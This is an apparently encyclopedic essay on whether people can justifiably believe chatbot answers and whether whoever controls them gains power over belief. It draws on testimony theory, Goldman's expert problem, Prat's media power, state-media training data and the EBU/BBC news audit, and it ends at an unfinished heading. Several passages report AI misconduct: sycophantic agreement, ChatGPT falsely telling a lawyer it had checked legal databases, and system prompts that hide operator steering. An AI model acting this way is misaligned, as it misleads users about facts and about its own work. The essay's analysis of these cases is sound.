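# Trust in AI as an Information Source and Power over Belief

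## What it means to trust an AI answer, and what power over belief is

Trust in AI as an information source concerns how people treat the facts, explanations and advice they get from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each of these programs runs on a large language model, which takes in text and computes what words are likely to follow. Work by philosophers, computer scientists, economists and political scientists bears on whether a person can reasonably believe a chatbot's answer, and whether someone who controls a source that many people believe gains political power over them.

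Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether rent control lowers rents, and the answer is yes. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, counted 65 studies of rents in controlled homes. In 56 of them controls lowered rents, in 6 they had no effect and in 3 rents rose. But of 17 studies of homes outside the controls, 14 found higher rents. So the chatbot's yes holds for tenants in controlled flats and, on most of the evidence, fails for their neighbours. (A count of studies also leaves out how large the effect is. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Brookings, controlled units typically rented at 40-plus percent below nearby uncontrolled ones just before the policy ended in 1994.)

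Whether the tenant is justified in believing the answer depends on how often the chatbot gets such things right and on what reason she has to think it does. Who could have changed the answer is a separate matter. She may have good grounds for believing today's "yes" even though the company behind the chatbot could change it to "no" next week. A wrong answer may also be a mistake that nobody wanted.

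### Trust, reliance, dependence and calibrated trust

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. They broadly agree that people who trust expect the other party to be competent and willing, and accept some risk of betrayal. The Conversation gives the example of a friend who promises to water your tulips while you are on holiday and lets them die. The friend has betrayed you, whereas a broken sprinkler would only have disappointed you. By this standard, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a chatbot, and theories of testimony, which explain when someone's word is a good reason to believe something, differ on how much this matters.

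A less demanding sense of "trust" is enough for most purposes. Trusting a source means expecting it to be competent and honest, and accepting its answers for that reason. With a chatbot, the expectation of honesty applies largely to the people who build and run it.

Reliance is what a person does with an answer. The tenant relies on the answer if she signs a petition because of it, or just keeps believing it, whatever she feels about chatbots. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude to a system overall and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice in each case. It recommends measuring them separately, since people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

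Trusting a chatbot and relying on its answers can each occur without the other. A tenant may think the chatbot is competent and honest but never consult it, because her sister is a housing lawyer. Or she may think that chatbots make things up but use the answer anyway, because a public meeting starts in ten minutes. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar pattern to the second case among students, who talked through their choices aloud and in interviews. They doubted the AI's competence and trusted human experts more, but often used the AI instead of the experts for fear of being judged.

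Dependence is reliance by someone who has no practical way to check the answer or to get it elsewhere. It doesn't require trust. A housing economist who accepts the chatbot's yes without looking it up relies on it but doesn't depend on it, because she could check Kholodilin's tables in a few minutes. A tenant who cannot follow the research and knows nobody who can depends on the chatbot if she relies on its answer, even if she is suspicious of it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes people with health questions in a similar position. They lack the medical knowledge to verify what a chatbot writes, so their real decision may be whether to ask it at all.

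Trust is calibrated when it is high where the source is accurate and low where it is not. The idea comes from research on automated machinery at work. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that designers in that field wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. Researchers there also required that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. By that standard, a tenant who believes an accurate chatbot because she likes its manner does not have calibrated trust, even though she happens to trust it the right amount.

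Measuring calibration takes two numbers, which *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, gives as the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers about housing, 80 right and 20 wrong. A tenant who accepts them all scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who rejects them all scores the reverse. The number of answers accepted is a poor measure on its own, because a person who accepts 80 may have accepted all 80 right ones, or 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Yet researchers often use how frequently people follow an AI's predictions as their measure.

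People also have to calibrate their trust separately for each topic. A well-calibrated tenant might accept the chatbot's account of the research on rents but doubt its account of last month's change to the city's ordinance. She could hold that view without asking the chatbot anything. She could also be well calibrated and still depend on the chatbot, if she knows which kinds of answer tend to be right but can't check the one in front of her.

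### How a chatbot's answer comes about

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They then repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the words that actually come next in that text. If most of the collected pages on rent control focus on housing shortages, the model will tend to write about shortages too.

Developers can change a model's answers by leaving pages out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, explains that its developers filtered Russian-language pages because Russian law suppresses all views but the state's on some topics, so the raw text would be one-sided. Governments can also influence models by filling the web with their own material. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues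 found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection that matched state-coordinated media. That was 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, but the share reached 24 percent among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. When the team further trained an open model on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time.

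No reader could see any of this in a single answer, but asking the same question in two languages gives a hint. When Waight and colleagues had people compare commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions, the raters found the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Such a gap shows that the language affects the answer, but the user still has to find out which answer is closer to the truth.

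The next stage is post-training, in which a developer shapes how the model answers. Workers score candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kinds of answers that score well. The developer chooses the workers, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their scores. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that these choices determine which perspectives dominate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier work in which small amounts of ideologically slanted data at this stage shifted a model's positions, and the effects spread across topics.

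A user who suspects that post-training has slanted a chatbot's answers can compare several chatbots. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) did this for the *Washington Post*, asking more than two dozen political questions and limiting each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent. OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that such short answers do not reflect how people use its products. Even if the figures are right, the companies' models could differ without anyone having intended it. In *Left Leaning Models* (2025), two OpenAI models gave different average scores to the same fiscal stimulus plan.

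Similarity between chatbots is just as hard to interpret. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had models from four companies divide up social budgets, found a common pattern and concluded that the bias came from the training text. That is plausible, but companies may also post-train their models in similar ways, which would produce the same pattern.

The third place to intervene is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator (the company running the chatbot) puts in front of every conversation. An operator can rewrite it without retraining anything. Andrew Hall of Stanford and his coauthors tested a benign use, instructing models to take a neutral stance. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users found the resulting answers less biased and were more likely to trust them. An operator could use the same prompt to tell a model to favour one side,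 and users usually do not see what the operator wrote. They cannot count on the chatbot to tell them either, because the prompt can order it not to mention the prompt's details, as the *Post*'s own test prompt did. Outsiders have to guess from the answers, as The Decoder did when it took a one-sided answer from Grok that matched Elon Musk's public stance as a sign of deliberate steering.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The software fetches pages and adds passages from them to the model's input, which the model uses to write its answer. Whoever runs the search decides which pages come first, and anyone who publishes pages that the search is likely to find also has some influence. Users can inspect this step most easily because chatbots often list their sources. According to the research that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews, access to sources may help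 people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak. A list of sources also leaves out the pages that the search passed over.

Finally, the answer can depend on the wording of the question, which the user controls. The economics site Econlib printed an undated ChatGPT answer to a question about the effects of rent control on the quantity and quality of housing, and the answer discussed landlords' reluctance to invest. A question about what rent control does for sitting tenants invites a different reply. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites evidence that a persuasive tone influences models much as it influences people. A tenant who writes that rent control definitely works may therefore get agreement, where a neutral question would have got the mixed evidence. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model sacrifices accuracy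 to agree with or flatter the user. She can test for it by asking again in other words, ideally in a fresh conversation, because earlier exchanges can also shift a model's stated positions, as the title of *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) indicates.

### Power over belief

Quite a few people can thus alter an answer, and most of them work out of the user's sight. Judging whether any of them has power over her requires a standard of comparison. In *Media Power*, the economist Andrea Prat (2018) measures a media organisation's power by how far it can get people to vote differently from how they would have voted after unbiased coverage. The same idea can be extended to beliefs and to chatbots. Power over belief is then the ability to make people believe or choose what they would not if the source reported without slant, which is a systematic lean in what a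 source says, stresses or leaves out.

Power over belief is measured by comparing what people believe after an AI's answer with what they would believe after an unslanted report, whatever they thought before asking. Suppose 30 of 100 voters favour a rent-control measure, and 60 would after a fair account of the evidence. If a chatbot gives them that account, 30 people change their minds, but nobody has exercised power over belief. If the chatbot's owner has the favourable studies left out and support stays at 30, the owner has determined 30 votes even though nobody's opinion has changed. Comparing polls from before and after would wrongly suggest power over belief in the first case and miss it in the second.

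An unslanted report may not exist. *AI Literacy* (2026), which draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, argues that all knowledge systems are selective and that selectivity is always a form of power. Two summaries of the same rent control literature, both written by the economist Kholodilin in 2024, show how much selection can slant a report without a single false statement. The abstract of his journal article, *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, first calls controls "quite effective" at slowing the growth of controlled rents, then mentions a wide range of adverse effects. His summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a market-oriented think tank, puts the "numerous negative effects" first and concedes the lower rents in a subordinate clause.

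The objection counts against any claim to have found the one neutral answer to whether a city should adopt rent control, because that depends on how much weight current tenants deserve against newcomers. It is weaker on narrower questions. A chatbot that denied that controls usually lower controlled rents would contradict 56 of 65 studies, whatever one's politics. A perfect baseline is also often unnecessary, because one can compare the same chatbot before and after somebody changed it. The difference in what its users believe is then the effect of the change, even if the earlier version was slanted.

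Political theorists have a wider idea of power, and the best-known account of it is Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974). *Lukes on power* (2010) notes that the second edition, published in 2005, reprinted the essay unchanged and added new chapters. Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. In the first, one side wins an open conflict, as when landlords defeat a rent-control bill in the council. In the second, the powerful control the agenda, so the bill never comes to a vote. In the third, they shape what people perceive, believe and want, so the tenants never think of asking for a bill.

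Power over belief belongs mainly to Lukes's third dimension, though it overlaps with the others. A chatbot that leaves rent control off a list of housing policies is setting the agenda in a small way, which belongs to the second dimension. Prat's measure counts beliefs only when they decide elections, which belongs to the first. Lukes's third dimension includes effects that the powerful never intended, so a slant that came from the training text could count if it served them. His theory also requires an account of people's real interests to show that somebody has led them away from those interests, and critics have strongly challenged him on this. Prat's definition requires only a view of what fair reporting would look like, which is a smaller assumption but still contestable.

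On either account, power is a capacity that a person can have without using. Prat (2015), in a draft of *Media Power*, computes how far an owner could swing an election under worst-case assumptions and warns that the result does not mean that media groups "can or will" exert such influence. This power also depends on the audience, including how much it trusts the source. Kurczy (2018), explaining the measure in *Who Controls the Votes?*, writes that a single source that reached every voter could in theory sway all of them if all were naive, and none if all were too sophisticated to be moved.

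Owners can also try to slant a chatbot's answers and fail. The social media site Gab advertises its chatbot, Arya, as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", but in Schaul's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. Whoever controls how an answer is produced has the opportunity to slant it, but they need skill to get the answer they intend, and it shapes belief only if the audience accepts it.

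These questions require several kinds of evidence. Philosophers consider whether a chatbot's word could justify a belief at all. Audits measure how often a chatbot is right by having outsiders put a fixed set of questions to a working system and grade the answers. Surveys measure who trusts and relies on chatbots, though not whether they should. For power over belief, formal models set upper limits, experiments measure how far an answer changes readers' views, and studies of newspapers, television and search engines show how slant in older media affected voters. Establishing whether an owner or a government has altered a chatbot's answers requires documented cases.

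## Whether an AI's word can justify a belief

A tenant who has read none of the 65 studies may believe that rent control lowers rents only because a chatbot said so. When someone's statement is your reason for believing something, philosophers call that reason testimony. Nearly all their theories of testimony are about human speakers. Some apply to chatbots with little change. Others base the hearer's justification on something in the speaker's mind, but philosophers who write about chatbots commonly assume that a language model has no beliefs or intentions in the ordinary sense.

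### What each theory requires of the speaker

Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume in the 18th century, hold that a hearer needs evidence before she may believe what someone tells her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that she must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and that she must have no outstanding reason to think the claim false. Reductionists worry that hearers would otherwise be gullible, since a person could justifiably believe a random blogger just because she knew nothing against him. These conditions don't require the speaker to have a mind, so a chatbot's word can justify a belief if its user has good evidence that its answers are reliable.

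Evidence that testimony is reliable is hard to get. Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. Critics object that its reliability varies too much for that, since your friends are probably very reliable about the music they like and less so about politics. A chatbot covers far more subjects than any friend, so the objection is stronger for chatbots. Local reductionists ask only whether this speaker is reliable on this kind of subject. A tenant can compare a chatbot's account of her lease with the lease itself, and a few such checks give her evidence of how reliable it is on leases. She can't do the same for research on rents. She would have to read somebody's test of the chatbot, which is also testimony. A strict reductionist would let her use it only if her confidence in the testers is ultimately based on things she has observed.

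Non-reductionists think this demands too much. Someone who arrives in a new country and asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the directions, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionists hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Whether this right extends to chatbots depends on its basis. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to have some sense of whom to distrust. A chatbot does not share that human nature. Tyler Burge's broader principle, which *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses, is that a person may accept anything that she understands and that is presented as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. A chatbot's answer can meet both conditions.

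The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses a thought experiment to argue against a presumptive right to believe any report we have no reason to doubt. Aliens drop a notebook containing what seems to be a report in English that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report, yet it would be irrational to believe it. Someone who used a chatbot with no idea of what it was would be in much the same position. A user who has heard that chatbots make things up already has a reason for doubt, so she no longer has the presumptive right. She needs evidence that answers of this kind are usually right, which reductionists require from the start.

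On the assurance view, a person who tells you something guarantees it to you, and this guarantee justifies your belief. The speaker must intend you to gain a reason for believing, and to gain it by recognising that intention. A fingerprint can be evidence even if nobody meant to leave it, but assurance has to be intentional, so a chatbot without intentions cannot give it. The company behind the chatbot could vouch for its answers, though a notice telling users to check them comes close to refusing to do so.

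Another of Lackey's cases suggests that the tenant may not lose much by lacking an assurance. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend has assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, it is hard to see why your belief is better founded than hers. Like Evelyn, the tenant has been given no assurance. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the tenant cannot complain that anyone broke a promise to her, but that doesn't make the answer any less likely to be true.

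Some theories require the speaker to know what she passes on, so a chatbot without beliefs would fail this requirement too. Opponents cite the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution from the textbooks without believing it. Her pupils seem to learn from her that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. If they do, a source can pass on knowledge it lacks. A chatbot resembles Stella in that people with knowledge wrote much of the text it was trained on. But Stella sticks to the textbook on purpose, whereas a model's output may or may not match it.

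Reliabilists say that a belief based on testimony is justified when the processes that produced it are reliable, and those processes can take place in a machine. Their theory also helps with captured sources, whose answers on some matter are fixed by someone with an interest in what people believe. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day, and she believes him. Fred made the story up for reasons of his own, but by luck it is true. Wilma did nothing wrong, but she doesn't seem to know where Barney was. Similarly, suppose a chatbot's operator has ordered it to answer that rent control lowers rents. The answer is true of most controlled flats, but a tenant who asked would have got it even if it had been false.

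Critics of reliabilism reply that a hearer may have no way to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. If two traffic reporters seem equally reliable to you but only one is, some versions of the theory imply that you are justified in believing one but not the other. That seems odd, because you have the same reason to believe each. The tenant faces this problem with any two chatbots whose records she doesn't know.

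### Instrument, testifier or authority

One response is to treat a chatbot's output as an instrument reading rather than as testimony. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues group beliefs formed from such output with beliefs formed by reading a thermometer, though they note that nobody can ask a thermometer follow-up questions or challenge its premises. On this view, the tenant should judge the chatbot by its accuracy, as she would a gauge, and need not ask whether it is honest.

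Accuracy is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a thermometer. A thermometer measures one quantity, so a few comparisons with a good one will show whether it works. A chatbot's correct answer to one question is much weaker evidence that it will answer the next one correctly. In March 2023, Heersmink or one of his coauthors asked Google and ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google answered 1503, but ChatGPT answered 1802, which could have misled the person asking.

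Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, suggests that a chatbot might also measure what many people say on a topic. That can be useful if those people are diverse and know the subject. Hill adds that hand-coding or restricted input could weaken the link between what people say and what the chatbot outputs. Post-training gives developers many chances to weaken it too.

Others still compare AI to a speaker. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, a paper mainly about AI systems' reports of their inner states, Petruzella (2025) observes that people treat chatbots as informants when they argue with them, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive. Petruzella relies on introspection and on how companies design their products, and concedes that this is not formal social science. The habit may also be a mistake, since a user who is given an apology and a new answer may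 be taking sycophancy for a correction.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends a more deliberate version. People should reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, as scientists use one system to model another, without claiming that the AI has a testifier's intentions. The thesis argues for this over redefining testimony to include machines. The tenant can then borrow rules that philosophers worked out for choosing among human experts. But she also has to know where the comparison fails, and the rules may depend on the very features a chatbot lacks.

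A stronger claim is that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, meaning that they are better placed than their users to reach the truth in some domain and that their users recognise this. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two definitions of an authority. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Others, including Rico Hauswald, require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange, drawing on Hauswald, says an AI system can qualify under the second definition. Lange also argues that the first definition must be wrong because it excludes AI systems, when it seems compelling that they already serve as authorities.

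That argument will not persuade anyone who denies the premise. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) holds that even highly accurate AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that something that cannot take responsibility or be held accountable cannot be an authority. Accountability does matter to a layperson, because an expert who may lose her licence has a reason to be careful. But a measured record is a much better guide where one exists, since a system that is right 99 times in 100 is that reliable even if it is careless. Lange's own standard excludes most products anyway, because it requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks and a way for users to notice trouble. He thinks that few current systems meet it easily, and that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical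 validation come closest.

### Magnus on judging a chatbot's answer

Most users have no test results and must judge the answer in front of them. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) examines five ways people decide whether to believe a claim they find online, and argues that chatbots undermine all five, at least in part.

People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. A language model trained on both chess games and chatter about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus calls such output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of something produced without concern for whether it is true.

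People also commonly use style to judge whether to trust a source. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a language model can reproduce the style without that knowledge. The content of an answer helps only when it is absurd. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows is wrong. An answer's plausibility is not a reason to believe it, because the chatbot does not separate its guesses from its assertions.

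One can also test a source with questions whose answers one already knows. A person who answers them well probably knows other things too, since it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where the questioner's did. But a chatbot's good answers on a familiar topic are little evidence that it will be right about an unfamiliar one. ChatGPT explained inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, quite well, but gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related idea that appears under that name in only a handful of papers. Finally, one can ask several sources, but Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that a person who also consults traditional sources hardly needs the chatbot.

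The argument about authority is the weakest of the five. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, so indifference to truth does not show that a source is inaccurate. Magnus makes a stronger objection when he points out that accuracy varies so much with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question that a single percentage for "chatbots" would mean very little. This is a good reason to measure each version on each subject, but it does not tell us what the measurements would show. Magnus's worked examples also come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and he grants that his survey does not prove that chatbots can't be trusted.

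Magnus's remarks suggest how to judge chatbots that search the web and list their sources. He writes that genuine citation involves consulting sources, which a computer does with an ordinary database query. As a cautionary example, he gives two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, though it had no access to them. A chatbot that searches the web does run queries, and a lawyer can open its link to see whether the case exists.

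Search therefore partly restores the appeal to authority, but the authority belongs to the cited page. If the tenant opens Kholodilin's article and reads it, the article is her ground for believing that controls lower controlled rents, and the chatbot has only helped her find it. If she doesn't open it, she relies on the chatbot to have chosen the right page and summarised it fairly. Kholodilin's two summaries of the same studies were both accurate but left very different impressions.

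The other methods gain less from links and search. Links can become one more way for an answer to look expert. Search should reduce failures like the one over the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis when a good page exists, but the tenant still can't infer from a good answer on one topic that good pages exist on the next. Asking a second chatbot doesn't add much if it retrieves the same pages as the first.

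### When the source is right more often than you

Even if the tenant establishes that a source is a better judge of some subject than she is, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues that she should set it aside. On this view, called preemption, an authority's testimony that a claim p is true "replaces my other reasons relevant to p and is not simply added to them", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her.

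The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. If a source is reliably right more often than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own judgment can only make you less accurate. Suppose the tenant is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and the source on 90 percent, and their errors are independent, so that a hard question for one is no harder than usual for the other. The table shows the results over 100 questions, and what they would be if the source were right only 60 percent of the time.

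| Source's accuracy | Both right | Only the source right | Only the tenant right | Both wrong | Source right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| 60% | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 18 of 46 (39%) |

If the tenant always adopts the better source's answer, she gets 90 questions right. If she tosses a coin whenever she and the source disagree, she gets about 80 right, ten fewer. These are the 63 questions that both answer correctly and about half of the 34 that only one of them answers correctly.

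However, the argument doesn't fully support Zagzebski's conclusion. A tenant who keeps her own opinion and weighs it correctly will also side with the source in every disagreement, because the source is still more likely to be right. She therefore gets 90 answers right too. A preemptionist, who lets the source's answer replace all her own reasons, should be 90 percent sure of every answer. The tenant who counts her own opinion should be 95 percent sure when she and the source agree (63 of 66) and 79 percent sure when they disagree. This difference matters if a mistake would be serious, because she can use disagreements to decide which answers are worth checking.

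All this assumes that she knows how accurate the source is on the subject. If it is 60 percent accurate, it is right in only 39 percent of their disagreements, and she does better to keep her own answer. Switching to the source's answer helps her only if the source is more accurate than she is. If she thinks it equally likely that the source is 90 percent or 60 percent accurate on this subject, its answer is right in only 56 percent of disagreements. A high average accuracy across all subjects doesn't help her if the source is weak on this one.

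She also has to know whether her errors and the chatbot's are independent. Suppose they have both learned from the same mistaken articles, so that she is wrong on every question the chatbot gets wrong. She is still right 70 percent of the time, and the chatbot 90 percent. Out of 100 questions, they agree on 80 and are right on 70 of those, or 87.5 percent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than before. When they disagree, the chatbot is always right. A sycophantic chatbot is worse. If it repeats whatever view she puts in her question, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and its answers are correct only 70 percent of the time, the same as hers.

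Critics of preemption also object that if a generally reliable pastor tells a believer that women are inherently inferior to men, preemption seems to permit her to believe him, because her own reasons against the claim no longer count. Lange thinks such objections apply more strongly to AI. Users who know that an AI's record is good but cannot follow its reasoning may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. AI systems can also shape what users see, which makes it hard to notice that a source has gone wrong. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI's unexplained verdict is left with no reasons she can examine.

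Lange therefore proposes treating an AI's output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He argues that users should defer to a recognised artificial authority except in four situations. The first is when the question lies outside the domain in which testers have validated the system, as a question about an ordinance passed last month might. The second is when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The third is when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees. The fourth is when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a clause in her lease that she never typed in.

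The rule works well for the pastor and the bad domain. It is closer to preemption than it looks, because a user who finds none of the four conditions defers, and the rule doesn't specify how sure she should be. The fourth condition is also easy to abuse, since an overconfident user can nearly always find something the system supposedly missed. The first two conditions require the same information as the arithmetic, namely how accurate the system is on this subject and in which direction it errs.

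Preemptionists have a related difficulty. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. If a chatbot denied that rent controls usually lower controlled rents, the tenant could revise her view of rents or of the chatbot. But she could revise her view of the chatbot only if she had kept the evidence that preemptionists say she should set aside.

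### Choosing between experts

John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons and couldn't assess them if she had them. He still held that people can gain knowledge this way. Goldman objects that a layperson could have no rational justification for blind reliance. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons when two experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

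Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because she often can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as some evidence of superior expertise. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give without knowing more. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly on almost any topic and produces rebuttals even to correct points, so neither its fluency nor its ability to answer every objection is much evidence of expertise.

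Agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to his word. If the tenant starts at even odds that rent control lowers rents, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time answers yes, the odds rise to 9 to 1. If a second, independent source of the same quality also answers yes, the odds rise by another factor of 9, to 81 to 1, or about 99 percent. But the odds stay at 9 to 1 if the second source is just as likely to repeat the first one's answer when it is wrong as when it is right, even if it repeats that answer only 80 percent of the time.

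In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, the case of a pure echo, where one source only repeats another, is a fair warning about chatbots, because their developers draw on overlapping text. Five chatbots that agree may count as one source or as something between one and five, and a user has no good way to tell which.

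Credentials work because people who have shown mastery of a field vouch for others. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is an appraisal by specialists who have graded its answers, but this goes out of date when the developer changes the model. On interests, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressures. But their owners have revenue to protect and sometimes political aims. Novices can rarely see who wrote a chatbot's system prompt or what it contains, though they can often find out who paid for a study.

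Goldman puts most hope in track records, which a novice could check even in a field she doesn't understand. Hardly anyone in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't. Similarly, someone who doesn't understand air conditioning can tell whether a repair has made the room cool again. A tenant can test a chatbot's advice about a broken boiler in this way, but not its answer about the average effect of rent control, because nothing she sees for herself will settle that question.

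*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that we should stop trying to solve the problem. Goldman is more hopeful, but he admits that novices will only occasionally know the track records of the experts they are judging. Once they have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. The tenant could extend some trust to the chatbot in the same way if housing researchers tested it and published the results.

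Their results would give her the kind of reason that Hardwig overlooked, but her position would still differ from a patient's. A doctor has reasons for a diagnosis, and a colleague can question them. When a chatbot gives her an unsourced answer, there may be nobody who has reasons for it. If so, she can rely only on the chatbot's track record, which has to cover the current version and questions like hers.

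## How accurate AI systems are when people ask them for facts

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers about the news. The EBU is an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions taken from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". A total of 271 journalists from these broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and applied a similar standard to other problems.

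The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The table gives the percentage for each kind of problem, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix. The last row also covers answers that added slanted wording to a broadcaster's reporting.

| Significant problem | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate statement | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
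| Inaccurate direct quote (of answers with quotes) | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Source missing or not supporting the claim | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Opinion given as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Too little context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Any of these | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

The 45 percent figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots state falsehoods. Gemini did worst overall because of its sourcing, yet it had the fewest significant inaccuracies in its general statements. Without Gemini, the figure falls to about 34 percent. On factual accuracy alone, the journalists judged half of all answers completely accurate and found only minor inaccuracies in another 31 percent.

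The test itself may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing errors. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often naming a broadcaster without linking to it. The study suggests that Gemini was responding to the request by naming the broadcaster rather than using its reporting. Most people probably don't type such a request. But many of the broadcasters normally block chatbots from reading their articles and lifted these blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get answers based on poorer sources.

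The graders also worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since chatbots use those organisations' articles and may take their readers. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the chatbots' names prevented favouritism between companies but not a general dislike of AI answers. But each broadcaster checked for clear evidence of every significant problem its journalists reported. Mixing in some answers written by people would have shown how many faults the same journalists find in human work.

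The risk of a significant problem also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 percent of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, detailed figures and questions that mix fact with opinion.

### What newer chatbots have changed

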